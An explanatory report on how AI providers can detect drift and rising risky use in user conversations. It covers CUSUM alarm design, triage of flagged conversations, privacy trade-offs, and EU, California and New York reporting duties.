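WildChat's conversations are dated, so researchers can study how real use changes. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided WildChat's English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 periods. They compared groups of prompts with MAUVE, a similarity measure that is close to 1 for nearly identical collections and close to 0 for very different ones. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but only 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. A general text monitor might therefore react more strongly to a launch in a new country than to a year of gradual change.

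The changes over time still affected how well models worked. Seegmiller and Preum trained one model on prompts from the early periods and another on data that also included later prompts. On prompts from a later period, the first model lost 53% of comparisons with the second and won about 30%. This is good evidence of input drift among real users, but the study didn't test an alarm or separate risky uses from harmless ones.

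None of these experiments ran an alarm on real conversations in date order while a rare category grew slightly or slowly. Researchers could do this with WildChat by labeling every conversation with one fixed classifier, using the first few months as a baseline, and then adding conversations from a rare category at a slowly increasing rate. They would know exactly when the change began, and the original data would keep its real seasonal patterns and returning users.

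WildChat is small for testing drift monitors. Its roughly one million conversations average about 2,500 a day, so a flagged rate of 0.10% would give two or three flags a day. A CUSUM set for one false alarm a year would take about two weeks to detect a rise to 0.15%. If both rates were ten times lower, it would take about two months. Thirteen months of data are also too few to check whether false alarms happen only once a year. Researchers could build longer series by resampling whole weeks, but these would repeat the same holidays and news events.

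A large provider could run a much better test on its own stored conversations. It could publish the number of false alarms and how long the monitor took to detect each size of rise, without releasing any conversations.

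## What should a provider do after an alarm?

Suppose the invented service's CUSUM alarm goes off on a Wednesday, a day after the flagged count rose from 100 to about 150. Staff know the flagged rate has probably changed, but not why. They can start with the checks that take a few hours and don't require anyone to read private conversations.

| Check | If risky use has grown | If it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
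| Run the current classifier on a daily sample from last month | About 100 flags, as before | About 150 flags, if the classifier has changed |
| Compare the products and countries in the sample with last month's | Similar proportions | Possibly a product or country that wasn't there before |
| Read 50 of the newly flagged conversations | About 32 are risky | About 15 are risky |
| Break down the flags by product, country and kind of use | Usually a large rise in a few places | Often a similar rise everywhere |

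The first check can't reveal extra false flags caused by new traffic, such as a surge in fantasy games, because it uses last month's conversations.

The sample can change when engineers add a product to the monitoring system. If a coding tool with a flagged rate of 0.60% starts supplying a tenth of the sample, and everything else stays at 0.10%, the overall rate rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. The risky conversations in the coding tool are real, but they may have been going on for months before the tool was added.

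For the third check, staff should draw 50 flagged conversations at random from this week and 50 from last month, then mix them and hide the dates, because reviewers who know which conversations set off the alarm may judge them more harshly. If staff treat 24 or more risky conversations among the new 50 as a sign of real growth, they will choose the wrong explanation about 1% of the time. About 22 of the old 50 should be risky. If reviewers find 35, they are probably judging more strictly than before. Staff should also label random unflagged conversations to find out what the classifier misses, but that takes too long for the first response.

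Suppose the breakdown by product shows that flags rose from 60 to 61 in the chat app, from 15 to 17 in the coding tool and from 25 to 72 in the programming interface. Staff can then divide those 72 flags by country, kind of use and account, since a single automated account could have caused the whole rise there. If flags had instead risen by half in every product, the most likely causes would be a change in the classifier or a new version of the model that replies differently to the same requests.

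Dividing the flags too finely produces false leads. If 100 ordinary flags a day are each equally likely to fall into any of 100 combinations of country and use, at least one combination will have five or more flags on about three days in ten by chance. Staff can check whether the same combination has five or more flags again the next day, which has less than a 0.4% chance of happening by luck.

### How serious are the new conversations?

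The flagged count treats a clumsy scam email and an attack on a hospital equally, so staff must also judge severity. Guru and colleagues sorted attackers into four tiers, from low to critical, and found that some common shortcuts for judging severity work badly. An attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the whole score. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only coding tools had similar levels of risk. Staff at the invented service therefore shouldn't assume the new conversations are more dangerous just because they came through the programming interface.

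The tasks attackers gave Claude were more informative. Some techniques used inside a network after breaking in, such as stealing stored passwords, were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts. But accounts with even the best single marker, moving from one computer to another, had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Staff therefore still have to read the conversations. If a conversation reveals an immediate danger to somebody, they should act without waiting for the other checks.

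### An alarm isn't evidence against a person

Suppose all 50 extra flags come from one country, which normally has 5 flags among 5,000 sampled conversations. It now has 55, so its flag rate is eleven times as high. But the classifier still flagged only 1.1% of the sampled conversations there, and living in that country is almost no evidence that a particular person has done anything wrong.

A flag on someone's own conversation is better evidence, but it doesn't justify an automatic ban either. Even if the rise is real, 55 of the 150 flags are false. Across the whole service, banning people for a single flag would mean acting on about 55,000 harmless conversations a day. Mistakes also happen with careful review, and about one in nine appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in early 2026.

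Investigators can use the alarm to decide where to look, but they need evidence from a person's own activity before banning them. The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that any one person's use is harmless.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

A provider can respond to a rise by changing how it handles a kind of request, without accusing the people who make it. Anthropic did this after its study of cyber misuse, although it was responding to a year of investigations rather than a published alarm. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic is expanding its classifiers and its probes, which are detectors that use a model's internal activity, to catch techniques associated with high risk scores. It is also developing ways to detect attacks in which an AI agent carries out many steps by itself. It now blocks prohibited requests to its most capable models, such as requests for ransomware, as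 they arrive.

Security professionals need help with some of the same tasks as attackers, such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers them three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident response, and is open to individuals as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and allows up to 75 users.
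- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It also warns that approved users may still face refusals and blocks on work the programme allows. These problems matter because a company that discovers an intruder in its network may not be able to wait two days for help.

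The programme could also change the flagged rate. If verified professionals accounted for 20 of the 55 false flags at the invented service, moving them to a separate monitor would cut the number of flags from 150 to 130 even if risky use stayed the same.

OpenAI responded to emotional dependence on ChatGPT partly by changing its tests. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. It describes a cycle in which staff define a harm, start measuring it, have outside experts review the definitions, change the model or product, and measure again. On difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader scored the updated GPT-5 as 97% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures,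 so the remaining 3% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

Such tests would also help a provider find the cause of an alarm. If flags for emotional reliance rose just after a release, but the new model did as well on the tests as the old one, the new model's replies would be a less likely cause of the rise.

### Setting a new baseline

If a new classifier caused the rise, staff can relabel the stored conversations and continue with a baseline of about 150. If risky use has grown, a person responsible for safety should decide whether to accept 150 as the new baseline and record the reasons.

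A provider that doesn't accept the growth can keep 100 as its target and use 150 as a temporary baseline for a second detector. With only the first detector, the alarm would keep going off and staff could miss a further rise. With the conservative threshold of 17.4, a CUSUM designed for a rise from 150 to 200 would detect it in about 2.3 days. Another, designed to check whether the response had lowered the flagged rate, would detect a fall from 150 to 100 in about 1.8 days. Staff would still need to check that the rate hadn't fallen because people had reworded their requests.

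### Choosing a false alarm limit from costs

One false alarm a year has been a convenient target for the invented service, but a provider can also calculate a target from costs. Suppose each false alarm takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, and staff read 200 private conversations, each of which the provider counts as a $20 intrusion. Suppose also that one false alarm in ten leads to a needless restriction that costs users $120,000. A false alarm then costs an average of $4,000 in staff time, $4,000 in lost privacy and $12,000 in needless restrictions, or $20,000 in total.

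On the other side, suppose one real rise from 100 to 150 flags happens each year, and each day of delay causes $50,000 of harm that the provider could have prevented. Let $A$ be the average number of years between false alarms, $C$ the cost of each, $n$ the number of real rises a year and $h$ the harm per day of delay. The expected yearly cost is approximately

$$\frac{C}{A} + n h\left(d_1 + \frac{\ln A}{g}\right)$$

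where $d_1$ is the delay with one false alarm a year, about 0.66 days, and $g$ is the evidence that CUSUM gains per day after the rise, about 10.8. Setting the derivative with respect to $A$ to zero gives the cheapest choice:

$$A = \frac{C g}{n h} = \frac{20{,}000 \times 10.8}{1 \times 50{,}000} \approx 4.3 \text{ years}$$

| Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
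|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 days | $240,000 | $22,000 | $262,000 |
| 1 year | 0.7 days | $20,000 | $33,000 | $53,000 |
| 4 years | 0.8 days | $5,000 | $39,000 | $44,000 |
| 40 years | 1.0 day | $500 | $50,000 | $50,500 |

Monthly false alarms are clearly too frequent here, but the total cost changes little as the average time between false alarms goes from one year to 40. This helps because nobody knows what dollar value to put on an intrusion on privacy. If the provider counted each conversation that staff read as a cost of $200 instead of $20, the best average time between false alarms would rise from 4.3 years to about 12, and detection would take only about two hours longer.

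It makes sense to set a limit that allows more false alarms for rare, severe risks than for common, milder ones. Suppose another category rises from 10 flags a day to 15, and its conversations are ten times as harmful, so a day's delay still costs $50,000. Evidence accumulates a tenth as fast, and the best average time between false alarms falls to about five months.

If most false alarms come from classifier changes or a poor baseline, fixing the measurements would help the provider more than adjusting the threshold.

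### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and thoughts of suicide that they may not have told anyone else. Under wide monitoring, a company stores and searches these conversations, even though nearly everyone involved has done nothing wrong. Hackers can steal the stored text and courts can demand it. A company that collected the text to count risky uses could later use it to investigate individuals. People who fear this may stop asking questions they have good reasons to ask.

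The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires participants to let the company retain data so that it can "monitor for harmful cyber misuse in the program and detect bad actors". By default, it also requires human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let eligible ones keep their data in cloud storage they control.

Retention seems a reasonable condition for people who ask for more dangerous capabilities. It is harder to justify for someone who uses the ordinary chat app, hasn't asked for special access and can't store the data on their own terms. The exemptions also make monitoring harder, since a provider can't relabel conversations it hasn't kept.

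Detecting drift requires much less data than investigating individuals. If the invented service kept only its daily samples for 90 days, it would hold 9 million conversations instead of 9 billion. Someone who had one conversation a day would have about a 9% chance of having any of them stored. The service could intrude even less by deleting the text quickly and keeping only labels and counts, but staff could then no longer read old flagged conversations to compare them with new ones. Adding noise to published counts doesn't protect the stored text.

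### What the law requires

A duty to report incidents applies once something has gone wrong. Among the main laws on advanced AI, only the EU's comes close to requiring providers to monitor trends in use before that happens.

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced ones. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the models' use. They must also report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

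Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, they agree to monitor models after release, with methods such as user feedback and privacy-preserving logs. They must also explain to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, and update the explanation if they have reason to believe something has materially undermined it, such as a material change in how people use the model.

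The code doesn't define a material change with a number, but providers have to list foreseeable conditions under which their explanation would no longer hold. A provider could include a flagged rate among these conditions, and crossing that rate would require an update.

*California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, focus on "critical safety incidents". These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A rise from 100 to 150 flags wouldn't by itself be a critical safety incident.

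| | Deadline for reporting an incident | Explicit duty to monitor changes in use |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, as part of monitoring after release |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None apparent |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None apparent |

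The two state laws could still make a provider's own promises enforceable. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. If a developer promised in its framework to investigate every alarm about biological weapons within two days, ignoring one could break the law. It would be much harder to enforce a general promise, such as Anthropic's statement that it regularly updates its detection methods based on how people use its models. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's law gives a new state office the power to make rules, so the state may add requirements later.

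The European Commission's *Article 72* sets out a more detailed monitoring duty under the AI Act, but it covers "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring. Their providers must systematically collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the law. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 or 2028. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by September 2027.

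Neither these laws nor the code appears to set a statistical standard for monitoring use, such as a maximum false alarm rate or detection delay. The European Commission's code mentions statistical significance and power only as ways to show that tests of a model are sound. Under the code, monitoring after release should be "appropriate", but the code does not specify whether a monitor that took a year to detect a 50% rise would qualify.
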